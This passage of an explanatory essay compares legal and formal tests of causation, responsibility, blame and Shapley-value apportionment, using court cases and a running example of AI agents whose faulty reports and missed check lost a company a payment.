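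Wright concedes that judges and jurors can't be expected to apply NESS in full, and proposes that in hard cases they ask whether the act was a relevant part, however small, of a completed story of how the injury came about. This is easier to follow, but it relies on the jury's intuition about what belongs in the story, and Wright makes much the same complaint about the substantial-factor test. West's *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recommends NESS to Scottish courts but finds no sign that American courts expressly use it, despite the attention it has received from American academics.

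### Stapleton's test

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton proposed a *targeted but-for test*, which stays closer to the ordinary but-for test. The court may first remove other factors, provided that the harm might still have occurred without them. If removing the defendant's act as well then prevents the harm, the act played a role. Suppose two hunters shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. The man still dies if the court removes only the second hunter's shot, but he lives if it then removes the first hunter's as well, so the first hunter contributed. The test also works for the creek, because once the court has removed six of the 26 mills, removing one more prevents the harm.

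Wright objects that the test doesn't distinguish a cause from a backup that never took effect. Bob poisons Mary's tea, and Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. Without the shot, she would have drunk the tea and died, but without either the shot or the poison, she would have lived. The test therefore counts Bob as a cause of her death, although she never drank the poison.

Stapleton would forbid the court to remove a factor that completely preempted the defendant's act. Wright calls this circular, because the court must already know which act preempted which. He is right if the aim is to define causation, but the test may still be useful in practice, since someone investigating a chain of agents can often tell from timestamps which message took effect first.

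### Harriet and the problem of slices

Robertson argues that people who made no real difference can count as causes under the causal-set approach. In his example, eight people carelessly lean on a car parked at a mountain overlook, and it rolls over the edge. Seven of them each push with 33 percent of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, pushes with 1 percent. Harriet and any three of the others supply exactly 100 percent, but those three alone supply only 99. Harriet therefore counts as a cause of the car's destruction, even though the other seven supplied more than twice the force required.

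The Third Restatement accepts this result and then excuses Harriet under section 36, which excludes trivial contributions to a causal set from the scope of liability. Robertson thinks this presents a factual judgment as a policy, since no ordinary person would say that Harriet did any harm. Wright answers that "Did it contribute, in even the slightest way?" is a separate question from whether anyone should pay for it. An advantage of his approach is that the court must give a reason for excusing her. It also means that knowing someone was a cause tells the court very little about how much they contributed.

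A second version of the example makes the sets harder to defend. The seven now push with 25 percent each, and Harriet with 2.5. Any four of the others can move the car without her, and any three plus Harriet reach only 77.5 percent, so she is not necessary in any set that counts each person's full push. To make her necessary, one has to count three of the others in full and only 22.5 points of a fourth person's push. Robertson objects that this scenario is wildly imaginary, and that the approach puts no meaningful limit on how to construct a set.

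Wright had already defended this kind of slicing. A person who pushed with 25 percent of the force did push with *at least* 22.5 percent, so the description is true of what happened. He also thinks who owns the contributions shouldn't affect the result. Suppose it takes 15 discharges to ruin the creek and 26 mills make one each. Every mill is a cause. Now suppose one company makes 15 of the discharges and another makes 11. The second company's share is neither necessary nor sufficient to ruin the creek, but its sewage has the same effect as before. Unless we slice the first company's share, the second company stops being a cause just because its competitor is large.

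This is persuasive for sewage, because amounts of sewage add up. It is less persuasive for an act with no natural parts, such as R1's report, which either contains the thief's account number or doesn't. But agents do sometimes combine quantities. Suppose the payment program added up confidence scores and paid when the total reached 100, and that R1 gave the thief's account a score of 100 and R2 gave it 2. R1's score was at least 98, and that fact together with R2's 2 is enough to reach 100. R2's score is necessary to that set, so under NESS R2 is a cause of the whole loss. An investigator who accepts that result will need a separate way to record how little R2 added.

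### Unused brakes

Fischer (1992) argues that courts need policy as well as facts to settle cases with multiple sufficient causes. His best examples involve two failures to act. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a company rented out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without pressing the brake pedal. Good brakes alone would not have helped, because the driver didn't use them, and neither would pressing the pedal alone, because the brakes didn't work.

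In 1985 Wright argued that NESS picks out the driver, since failing to press the pedal is enough for the car not to stop, whatever state the brakes are in. Fischer pointed out that the argument can be reversed, since bad brakes are enough for the car not to stop, whatever the driver does. Wright admitted that his explanation had been too brief and added a rule about order. Brakes operate only when someone tries to use them, so the defect has no effect if the driver never tries. He contrasted this with a fire that can be prevented only by turning off two switches, each assigned to a different person. Neither switch depends on the other, so if both people forget, both failures are causes.

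A similar case could arise if K failed to object and the payment program also had a fault that made it ignore objections. On Wright's account, K's silence caused the loss and the fault did not, because no objection reached the faulty part. K's maker would reply that an objection would have been useless. Wright's rule matches what most courts have decided in such cases, but it requires an investigator to know both which conditions were present and how the mechanism works.

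William Prosser, who wrote a leading treatise on torts, suggested another solution for the car case. If the brakes had worked, the pedestrian could have sued the driver successfully, and if the driver had pressed the pedal, the pedestrian could have sued the rental company successfully. Each could therefore be liable for destroying the pedestrian's claim against the other. Robertson notes that courts have given this idea very little support.

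### When the other cause is innocent

In *Anderson* itself, nobody knew how the other fire had started. If lightning caused it, the railway could argue that the owner would have lost the property even if everyone had behaved perfectly.

The first two Restatements would still hold the railway liable. Michael Green, one of the two professors who drafted the relevant part of the Third Restatement, came to think this was inconsistent with how courts normally calculate damages. Suppose someone shoots a parachutist whose parachutes have all failed, a few seconds before he hits the ground. The shooter may owe almost nothing, because the victim had only seconds to live. But if the bullet strikes at the same instant as the ground, the *Anderson* rule would seem to require full damages. Robertson admits the tension but prefers accepting it to discarding a rule that so many courts have followed.

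Wright separates causation from compensation. The railway's fire is a cause whether lightning or a careless neighbour started the other fire. But the owner's claim to compensation depends on being worse off because of other people's wrongs, and the owner isn't if lightning started the other fire. Section 27 now makes a similar separation. According to Sebok (2024), it treats the tort as complete even when the other cause is innocent and leaves the amount of damages to the Restatement's volume on remedies.

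Kohn, in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, describes a nursing home that negligently fails to give its staff protective equipment, and the staff expose a bed-bound resident to the virus. Another resident, whose brain injury prevents her from understanding the danger, exposes the bed-bound resident at the same time. If an innocent second cause excuses the wrongdoer, the home can escape liability by pointing to the other resident.

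The argument is of limited use to R1's maker. Suppose R1 was careless but R2 was taken in by a forgery that would have fooled anyone. R1's maker could argue that R2's innocent mistake would have lost the money anyway, but that is true only because K failed to compare the number with the contract. If every agent had done its duty, K would have stopped the payment, so the company is still worse off because of someone's wrongdoing. The maker would have a good argument only if the thief had also forged the contract.

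### How courts treat many small contributors

When a harm has many contributors, courts have often relaxed the but-for test without adopting NESS. In *Wardlaw v Bonnington Castings* (1956), a worker developed lung disease from silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of the dust. The House of Lords found causation because that portion had "materially contributed" to the disease. West thinks the phrase is so vague that a judge can use it to reach whatever conclusion seems intuitively right.

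The UK Supreme Court considered many more contributors in *FCA v Arch Insurance* (2021). Many small businesses were insured against losses from a disease outbreak within a set distance, typically 25 miles. When the government restricted businesses across the country in March 2020, insurers argued that it would have done the same without the cases near any one business. That was probably true, but the same could be said of the cases in every other area. The court compared the situation to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. It held that each case of the disease was an equally effective cause of the restrictions, so the local cases were sufficient to trigger cover. This is in effect NESS reasoning, although the court was interpreting insurance contracts, not setting a general rule for torts.

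In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court was less willing to treat each contributor as a cause of the whole. Doyle Paroline had possessed two images of a woman's sexual abuse as a child, and thousands of other people had obtained images of her. She sought nearly $3.4 million from him for therapy and lost income, under a law that requires offenders to compensate their victims. Nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without his offence. The majority thought it would be perverse to leave her with nothing because so many people had wronged her, but it refused to make Paroline pay for the whole loss. It told the lower court to order an amount that reflected his relative role. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought the law as written gave no way to calculate such an amount, while Justice Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for all of it.

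The two courts agreed that a wrongdoer can't escape liability merely because there were many others, but they had different problems to solve. An insurer's cover either applies or doesn't, so it was enough to find that the local cases were a cause. Paroline's sentence required a number, which neither the but-for test nor the NESS test provides.

### The lost payment again

If the baseline is each agent doing its duty, K is the only but-for cause of the lost 90,000 dollars. R1 and R2 each fail the test because the loss would still have occurred if only one of them had done its duty, as with the two railways.

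Under the NESS test, R1, R2 and K were all causes of the loss. R1's false report, the payment program's rule and K's failure to object were together enough to lose the money, and the last two would not have been enough without the report. The same is true with R2's report in place of R1's, and K's failure to object is necessary to both sets. Under Section 27, R1 and R2 are also causes, because each would have been a but-for cause if the other had reported the right number. Stapleton's test gives the same result.

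The tests differ if the payment had already gone out on R1's report when R2's arrived. Under NESS, R2 is no longer a cause, since its report triggered nothing. Under Stapleton's test, R2 is still a cause unless the investigator applies her exception for preempted acts. Under the but-for test, K is still the only cause, because without R1's report, R2's would have triggered the payment a moment later.

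NESS gives the more sensible list of causes, but it still needs a baseline. The condition that brings K into the set is the absence of any objection, and only K's duty to check the number distinguishes it from the other agents that stayed silent. Wright applies the test only to the wrongful aspect of what someone did, so an investigator has to decide what duty K had to the company before asking whether its silence was a cause.

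## Degrees of responsibility in causal models

To apply the NESS test, an investigator has to know which sets of conditions were sufficient for the harm. A *structural causal model* represents that knowledge as a set of variables, the values each can take, and equations for how each variable responds to the others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define what it means for one particular event to cause another, and the degree of responsibility builds on their definition.

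### The payment as a model

The causal model of the lost payment has four variables. R1 and R2 represent the two agents' reports, and each equals 1 if the agent reported the thief's account number and 0 if it reported the right one. K equals 1 if the checker objected and 0 if it didn't, and L equals 1 if the company lost the money. The equation for L sets it to 1 when at least one of R1 and R2 is 1 and K is 0. In the actual run, R1 = 1, R2 = 1, K = 0 and L = 1.

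Whatever led the agents to act as they did, such as the forgery R1 read, is *exogenous*, meaning it is determined outside the model. Only variables inside the model can be causes. The payment program has no variable of its own because its rule is part of the equation for L.

To find out what an objection would have done, we set K to 1, keep the other equations the same and recalculate, which gives L = 0. The equations work in one direction only, so if the thief returned the money, L would change but R1's report would not.

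### When an act counts as a cause

There are three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. The simplest is the most recent, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states as three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened if the act had taken some other value, with some of the other variables (possibly none) held at the values they actually had.
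3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause.

If we hold nothing fixed, the second condition is the but-for test, so K's failure to object is a cause. R1's report alone fails this test, because R2's report would still have led to the loss. Correcting both reports would have prevented the loss, but correcting either one alone would not, so the pair is a cause and each report is part of it.

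Holding variables fixed matters in cases of preemption. Suppose the program had already paid on R1's report when R2's arrived. We add variables P1 and P2 for payments on R1's and R2's reports, where P2 can be 1 only if P1 is 0. To test R1, we hold P2 at its actual value, 0, and correct R1's report. Neither payment happens, so R1's report is a cause. If we correct R2's report instead, the program still pays on R1's, and holding other variables at their actual values would not prevent this, so R2's report is not even part of a cause.

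The 2001 and 2005 versions also let the investigator give other variables values that they never had. In the original case of simultaneous reports, if R2 had reported the right number, the loss would depend on R1, and vice versa, so each report counts as a cause by itself. To keep this from making everything a cause, the older versions require that the harm still occur when we restore the act, even if we return events on the path between them to their actual values. R2's late report fails this check because the harm does not occur when we restore the report and keep P2 at 0.

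The 2001 version of the check can wrongly count an action as a cause. In an example from Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with a different gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it lets us imagine that B fired and C didn't. The 2005 version fixes this by requiring the harm to occur whichever of the imagined changes we make. If we change only C's action, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

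The 2005 version still gives the wrong result in some elections. Suppose 17 people vote for one candidate, two vote for another and nobody votes for a third. The definition lets us imagine eight of the 17 switching to the third candidate, which makes the count 9–2–8. One of the two dissenters could then create a tie by also switching to the third candidate, so both dissenters count as causes of the win they voted against. Similarly, if agents voted on whether to send a payment, an agent that voted no could count as a cause of sending it. The 2015 version avoids this result.

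### What NESS leaves out

Halpern argues that the NESS test needs the same machinery, because it never defines "sufficient". In a variant of the poisoned-tea case, the victim drinks the tea, but the gunman shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for her death, so the poisoner seems to be a cause. Wright answers that a sufficient set must also include the victim being alive when the poison takes effect, and she is already dead by then.

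Halpern replies that the shorter set of conditions was already sufficient, since anyone who drinks the poison will die, whether of the poison or of something else first. If we must add conditions, we might also have to add that the victim was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote, and it is unclear where to stop. A causal model limits the conditions to the chosen variables, and the equations determine what follows from them. If the model includes a variable for whether the victim was alive when the poison took effect, it counts the shot, not the poison, as a cause of death.

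In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern sketches a version of NESS that uses causal models and reports that it often agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. The two agree about the lost payment, except that the research agents' reports count as parts of a cause under the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

### From causes to degrees

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an act's *degree of responsibility* for a harm as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change to make the harm depend on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

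If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch, making the count 6–5, before any one vote decides the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1.

For the lost payment under the duty baseline, K has degree 1, because an objection from K would have been enough to save the money. R1 and R2 have degree 1/2 each, because changing one's report would make a difference only if the other's had already changed. Under the absence baseline, K's degree falls to 0, because there is no objection whether K is silent or absent. R1 and R2 still have degree 1/2 each.

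These degrees can't be used as shares of the damages because they don't always add up to 1. Under the duty baseline they add up to 2, so a company that multiplied each degree by its loss would claim 180,000 dollars for a loss of 90,000. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6. They add up to 1 under the absence baseline, but only because R1 and R2 were substitutes. If the program had needed both reports before paying, each would have had degree 1.

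A degree of responsibility can also depend on how strange a hypothetical situation we allow. When the program has already paid on R1's report, holding P2 at 0 makes R1 decisive with no other changes, so R1's degree is 1. But in that situation, the program receives R2's false report, gets no objection and still doesn't pay. If we rule this out because it breaks the program's rule, we have to change R2's report as well, and R1's degree falls to 1/2.

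Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition", since it counts changes without regard to their size. Suppose again that the program adds up confidence scores and pays when the total reaches 100, and that R1 gave the thief's account 100 and R2 gave it 2. If R1 could have given any whole number from 0 to 100, the 2005 version makes R2 a cause with degree 1/2, because one change, lowering R1's score to 99, makes the payment depend on R2's two points.

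He suggests, as an alternative, counting how many of the possible changes would make the act decisive. R2's points matter only if R1's score is 98 or 99, which is two of the 100 other scores R1 could have given, so R2's degree would be 0.02. This is a much better measure of how little R2 added. He also cites experiments suggesting that people consider the number of ways an act could have become decisive. The 2015 version excludes R2 because lowering R1's score is enough to save the money.

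### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is an agent's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it considered possible before it acted and weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Each of the ten marksmen, only one of whom had a live bullet, has degree of blame 1/10 because he thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the bullet was his. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet has degree of blame 1, even though he fired a blank.

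Now suppose R1 saw no warning and thought there was a 4 percent chance that the account number was false, while R2 had seen a fraud warning and should have put the chance at 80 percent. Suppose both expected the other research agent to report the same number and K to miss half of all false numbers. If the number is false and K misses it, each research agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Otherwise there is no loss. R1's blame is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, and R2's is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. R2 is therefore more to blame than R1, even though their degrees of responsibility are equal.

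It also assigns almost no blame to an agent that ignores a fraud warning but has a good checker behind it, which is less welcome. If K normally missed only 1 percent of false numbers, for example, R2's blame would fall to 0.004.

The definition doesn't specify which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern distinguish what the doctor who didn't know his drug was dangerous believed, what he should have believed, and what he believed after the patient died, and they note that different legal theories have used all three. The 80 percent figure for R2 is a judgment about what R2 should have believed, which is another way the calculation can depend on a duty.

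### How the baseline enters the model

The Halpern–Pearl definition counts an act as a cause if *any* allowed alternative would have prevented the harm, so the modeller implicitly sets the baseline by deciding which alternatives to allow. If the model allows K to be absent or to object, K is a cause, because one of those would have saved the money. To get the absence baseline, the modeller has to exclude objecting. If the model allows K to verify the account either by phoning the forged number or by reading the contract, K is again a cause. This matches the California court's refusal to let the hotel without a lifeguard choose the more convenient alternative.

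Halpern uses one of Wright's pollution cases to show that whether a defendant counts as a cause can depend on which values the model allows. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause the injury. If the first defendant could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second is not a cause. But if the first could have discharged 4 units, the second is a cause under the 2005 version, because 4 plus 13 is enough and 4 alone is not. Halpern thinks the answer should depend on whether the first defendant had an on-off switch or could control the amount. An investigator can therefore settle at least some disputes about slicing by checking which outputs an agent was able to produce.

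The modeller also decides what is *normal*. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, where the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him and he stays ill. If every doctor has a variable in the model, all 100 failures to treat him count as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), avoid this by ranking how normal possible situations are. To show that an act was a cause, an investigator may use only situations at least as normal as what actually happened. It is more normal for the assigned doctor to treat Billy than to forget, but less normal for an unassigned doctor to step in. So only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. The same ranking would exclude the translation agent that could have emailed a warning about the payment but had no duty to.

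A ranking can follow different norms, as Kaiserman's default events can. An objection from K is at least as normal as silence, whether the ranking is based on K's instructions or on how often K objects, so K's degree is 1. But if the ranking is based on frequency, a checker that missed 90 percent of false numbers would have degree 0, because an objection from it would be unusual. The worst checkers are therefore excused, as they are with a fresh draw from an agent's own policy. *Graded Causation and Defaults* points out that people can agree on the structure of a case and still disagree about causes because they use different rankings.

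### Can the modeller choose the verdict?

Halpern concedes that normality rankings worsen an existing problem. A modeller can defeat any claim of causation by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every situation needed to prove the claim. The table shows how different modellers could treat the same log of the lost payment.

| Modeller's choice | R1 | R2 | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| K could have objected | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
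| K could only have been silent or absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| An objection is less normal than silence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| R2's false report is part of the background | 0 | Not in the model | 1 |
| The model has a variable for "R2's report alone triggered the payment" | 1/2 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the most worrying, because the added variable looks harmless. It equals 0, since R1's report triggered the payment too. R2's maker then rewrites the program's rule so that, unless K objects, it pays if R1's report is false or the new variable is 1. The program still makes the same payments in every case. But if we hold the new variable at 0, correcting R1's report now prevents the payment, whereas correcting R2's still doesn't, so R2 no longer counts as a cause.

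Halpern builds the same model for the forest fire and considers the result desirable, because adding the variable shows that the modeller cares specifically about whether lightning was involved. This defence is weak in a dispute over blame, because R1's maker could add the mirror-image variable. If the model has variables for R1 alone, R2 alone and both together, both reports count as causes again. Requiring similar agents to be modelled in the same way would block this trick, but not those that change K's degree of responsibility.

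Halpern (2014) proves in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that adding variables can switch an act between cause and non-cause endlessly, even if each addition preserves every relation already in the model. A modeller adds a variable for a condition that always holds and supposes that, if it had failed, the harm would have depended on the act. Another variable can then cancel the first one's effect, and so on.

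With suitable assumptions about normality, an added variable may turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back, because the situations needed to do so are too abnormal. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) also suggests checking whether the verdict settles as the model gets more detailed. If it does, that is a good reason to accept the model. Extra detail along an existing causal path should not change the verdict, but a new path might, as happened when we added P1 and P2.

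Halpern's general reply is that disputes about causes are often disputes about models, and that it helps to argue about the models openly. This is persuasive for the equations, because an engineer can test whether an objection from K would have stopped the payment. But the choices that change K's degree of responsibility from 1 to 0 don't change the equations, so no test of the program can settle them. The best protection is probably to make those choices before anything goes wrong. Halpern mentions an analysis of software errors in which the program's specification determined the variables. A company could likewise write down each agent's permitted actions and duties when it sets up the chain.

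### Agents that react to each other

The example so far assumes that K would have stayed silent whatever R1 and R2 reported. If K instead objected whenever their numbers differed, a correct report from either research agent would have made K object, which would have saved the money. R1, R2 and K would then each have degree of responsibility 1.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents that act over several rounds and see only part of the situation. Its model records each agent's *information state*, which is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies.

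The 2015 version counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have seen the antidote go into the wine and poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. A security agent facing an attacker who watches its defences could be in the same position.

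Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a minimal set of acts that would have to change to prevent the harm. An act in this set is a cause if its agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation as it actually had. Otherwise, the act is only a *contingency*, a change we have to assume. The assassin's act forms a minimal set by itself, so the bodyguard's act is no longer a cause.

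They also found that an agent can lower its own degree of responsibility by being more persistent. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink at the first opportunity, but would otherwise have done so at a later one. Two of his acts would have to change to save the victim, so the usual formula gives him 1/2. Without the backup plan, he would get 1. By the same formula, a payment agent would be less responsible for a transfer if it was set to retry until the transfer went through. They propose leaving an agent's own contingencies out of the count, which gives the assassin 1 in both cases.

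To see how often these problems arise, they simulated a card game between two teams of two, with 50 games at each of five sizes, and analysed the games that one team failed to win. That team made 12 plays in each six-card game. In at least half of the games, the 2015 version wrongly counted two or more of those plays as parts of causes, even though the player would have had different information in the imagined game. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest combined change was between 50 and 112 percentage points, depending on the formula.

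The players followed simple rules that the researchers knew in full, and the program searched every alternative. Language-model agents are harder to analyse. When agents act partly at random, several causal models can fit their behaviour equally well but give different predictions of what would have happened in a particular run.

### Tasks that nobody reached

A chain may also fail because several agents don't do their tasks. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) turns a plan into a causal model in which an agent performs a task if the earlier tasks have made it possible and the agent intends to do it. An agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, where k is the number of variables we have to change or hold fixed to show causation, and m is the number of changed variables that the agent controls. If there is more than one way to show causation,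 the agent gets the highest value.

Suppose one contractor must prepare a road and later surface it, and another must lay cables in between. The first contractor does neither job, so the second can't start. If the second would have laid the cables, the first contractor's two failures are the whole cause, so its degree of responsibility is 2/2 = 1 and the second's is 0. If the second wouldn't have laid them anyway, there are three failures, and the degrees are 2/3 for the first contractor and 1/3 for the second. The first contractor's degree is lower in this case because the second would have failed to do a job it never had the chance to start.

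Since nobody observed the second contractor's intention, Alechina and colleagues calculate blame by averaging over the possibilities. If there is an even chance that the second contractor was unwilling, its blame is 1/6. They suggest presuming that agents intend to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it, which reduces the second contractor's blame to 0. An engineer could test a software agent whose input never arrived by supplying the input and seeing what the agent does.

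The fractions also depend on how the plan divides the work. If it listed the cables as two tasks and the second contractor was unwilling to do either, that contractor's degree would be 2/4 instead of 1/3.

Redundancy makes degrees of responsibility harder to compute. Alechina and colleagues show that the degrees are quick to calculate when there is only one way to make each task possible. When there are alternatives, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that computing full degrees of responsibility is intractable for all but very small systems. Looking only for causes above a chosen degree is manageable, so someone investigating a large chain of agents may have to settle for finding the most responsible ones.

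## Shapley shares of a harm

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they can't serve as shares of a loss. The *Shapley value* avoids this problem by dividing up the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which groups of players produce something together and must split the proceeds. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it the canonical starting point for allocating contributions, and *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have recently applied it to systems of language-model agents.

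### What each group would have caused

The calculation needs a value v(S) for every group S of agents, which is the harm that would have resulted if the agents in S had acted as they did and all the others had acted at their baseline. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the method to torts and points out that only the value for the full group is a harm that happened, while every other value is counterfactual. Three agents form seven groups, but 20 agents form more than a million, so in a large system an investigator can only estimate the shares from a sample.

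In the lost-payment case, with duty-compliant conduct as the baseline, a group causes the loss only if it contains K and at least one research agent. Suppose all three agents start at the baseline and switch to their actual conduct one at a time, and we assign each agent the harm its switch adds. In the order R1, R2, K, the company loses nothing until K switches and then loses 90,000 dollars, so K bears the whole loss. The same is true in the three other orders in which at least one research agent goes before K. If K goes first, the loss occurs when the next agent switches, which is R1 in one order and R2 in the other. Averaged over the six orders, K's share is 60,000 dollars, and R1 and R2 have 15,000 each.

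The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

share of i = sum, over all groups S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents and s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the chance that, in a random order, exactly the agents in S switch before i. With three agents, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. K adds nothing to the empty group and 90,000 dollars to each of the other groups, so its share is (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) × 90,000 = 60,000 dollars.

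The imagined orders don't depend on who actually acted first. Suppose the program had already paid on R1's report when R2's arrived. R2's report would still have triggered the payment if R1's had been right, so every v(S) is the same as before and R2's share is still 15,000 dollars. R2 is excused under both the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition, but not under Shapley shares, because v(S) depends only on whether the loss would have occurred, not on how.

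### Why the but-for test misses contributors

In these terms, the but-for test counts only what an agent adds when all the others are already present. Each of the two careless railways adds nothing if the other's fire is already there, but adds the whole harm if it goes first, so its Shapley share is one half. Ferey and Dehez criticize the but-for test mainly for ignoring what an agent adds to smaller groups.

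According to *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, the NESS test and the Shapley value both use the amount of injury that an injurer adds in different situations. The NESS test looks for one situation in which the injurer adds the whole injury, while the Shapley value averages the additions over all situations. That average gives courts the number they need in cases like *Paroline*.

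Ferey and Dehez take one of their examples from the Third Restatement. Three people carelessly lean on Paul's car at a lookout, and it rolls down the mountain. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so nobody is a but-for cause. But if the three are added one at a time, the second person is the one who makes the car move. Each person is second in a third of the possible orders and so has a share of 1/3.

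In another example, three firms poison a salmon pond, where more than 75 units of a chemical will kill the fish. Firm 1 pours in 50 units and the others 30 each. Firm 1 is necessary for the harm, since the other two together supply only 60 units, but it is not sufficient. It is the only cause under the but-for test, whereas its Shapley share is 2/3 and firms 2 and 3 have 1/6 each. The lost payment under the duty baseline has the same structure, with K in place of firm 1.

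The shares depend on whose help can change the outcome, which may have little to do with how much each person did. In Robertson's example, Harriet pushes a car with 1 percent of the force needed to move it, and seven others push with 33 percent each. Any four of the eight can move the car and no three can, so the formula treats all eight as interchangeable and gives Harriet a share of one eighth. If the seven push with 25 percent each and Harriet with 2.5 percent, it takes four of the seven whether she helps or not, so her share is zero. The shares should reflect how little Harriet did, but she gets either no blame or as much as someone who pushed 33 times as hard.

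Combining contributors can have a similar effect. Ferey and Dehez quote Michael Green's hypothetical case of a worker who gets cancer after 100 units of asbestos exposure. If 21 defendants each supply 5 units, each one's share is 1/21. If one defendant supplies 100 units and another supplies 5, the second defendant's share is zero, even though it supplied the same 5 units.

### The lost payment under three baselines

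We only have to recalculate v(S) to switch from the duty baseline to another. Under the absence baseline, K's silence makes no difference, so any group that includes a research agent causes the loss.

Suppose the baseline is a fresh draw from each agent's own policy. Suppose also that each research agent reports the thief's account 20 percent of the time, independently of the other, and that K passes half of all false numbers. If we redraw both reports, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If we also redraw K's decision, the expected loss is 0.36 × 0.5 × 90,000 = 16,200 dollars. The table gives the expected loss for each group.

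| Agents that act as they did | Duty baseline | Absence baseline | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16,200 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 32,400 |
| R1 or R2 | 0 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| R1 and R2 | 0 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| K and one research agent | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| All three | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

Applying the formula to each column gives these shares, in dollars:

| Baseline | K | R1 | R2 | Assigned to nobody |
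|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-compliant conduct | 60,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Absence | 0 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| Fresh draw from own policy | 35,400 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 16,200 |

K's maker would prefer the absence baseline, and the makers of R1 and R2 would prefer the duty baseline. The choice makes a difference of 60,000 dollars to K's maker. Averaging over the orders doesn't settle the disagreement, because v(S) already depends on the baseline. Researchers who use Shapley values to explain predictions have a similar disagreement about what should replace a missing input.

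No agent is blamed for the last 16,200 dollars, because agents with these error rates would have lost that much on average anyway. The company may not accept this, since it installed a checker to reduce that risk. The fresh-draw baseline also still assigns more blame to an agent for being more reliable. K's share would rise to about 70,000 dollars if it normally passed only 1 percent of false numbers, and would be zero if it passed all of them.

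### What the axioms mean for blame

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four requirements, or *axioms*, for dividing what a group produces.

*Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the difference between the actual harm and the harm with everyone at baseline. For a victim, this means full compensation and no more. Efficiency also assumes that a group's blame can be fully divided among its members, which some philosophers deny. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which uses the Shapley value to divide blame this way, cites an argument by Cooper that collective moral responsibility is not always divisible.

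*Symmetry* means that two agents get equal shares if they add the same harm to every group. R1 and R2 therefore each get a share of 15,000 dollars under the duty baseline, even if a perfect forgery fooled R1 while R2 ignored a fraud warning. Distinguishing them requires considering more than causation. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a version of the Shapley value with unequal weights matches the Third Restatement's procedure, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

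The *null player* axiom gives a share of zero to an agent that never adds any harm. Ferey and Dehez imagine a driver named Smith who is speeding on a distant highway while three people push Paul's car over the edge. Smith is breaking the law but owes nothing for the car. A zero share seems obvious for Smith but less so for K, which is also a null player if the baseline is absence.

*Additivity* means that when two harms are added together, each agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two. Suppose A and B pollute a lake and destroy one fish farm, and B and C destroy another. Each polluter owes the same total whether a court hears the cases together or separately. Additivity also makes it easy to combine baselines. An investigator who gives equal weight to duty and absence can average the first two rows of the table of shares, which gives each agent a share of 30,000 dollars.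 This is a compromise between those who favor each baseline, though neither side has a reason to accept the weights.

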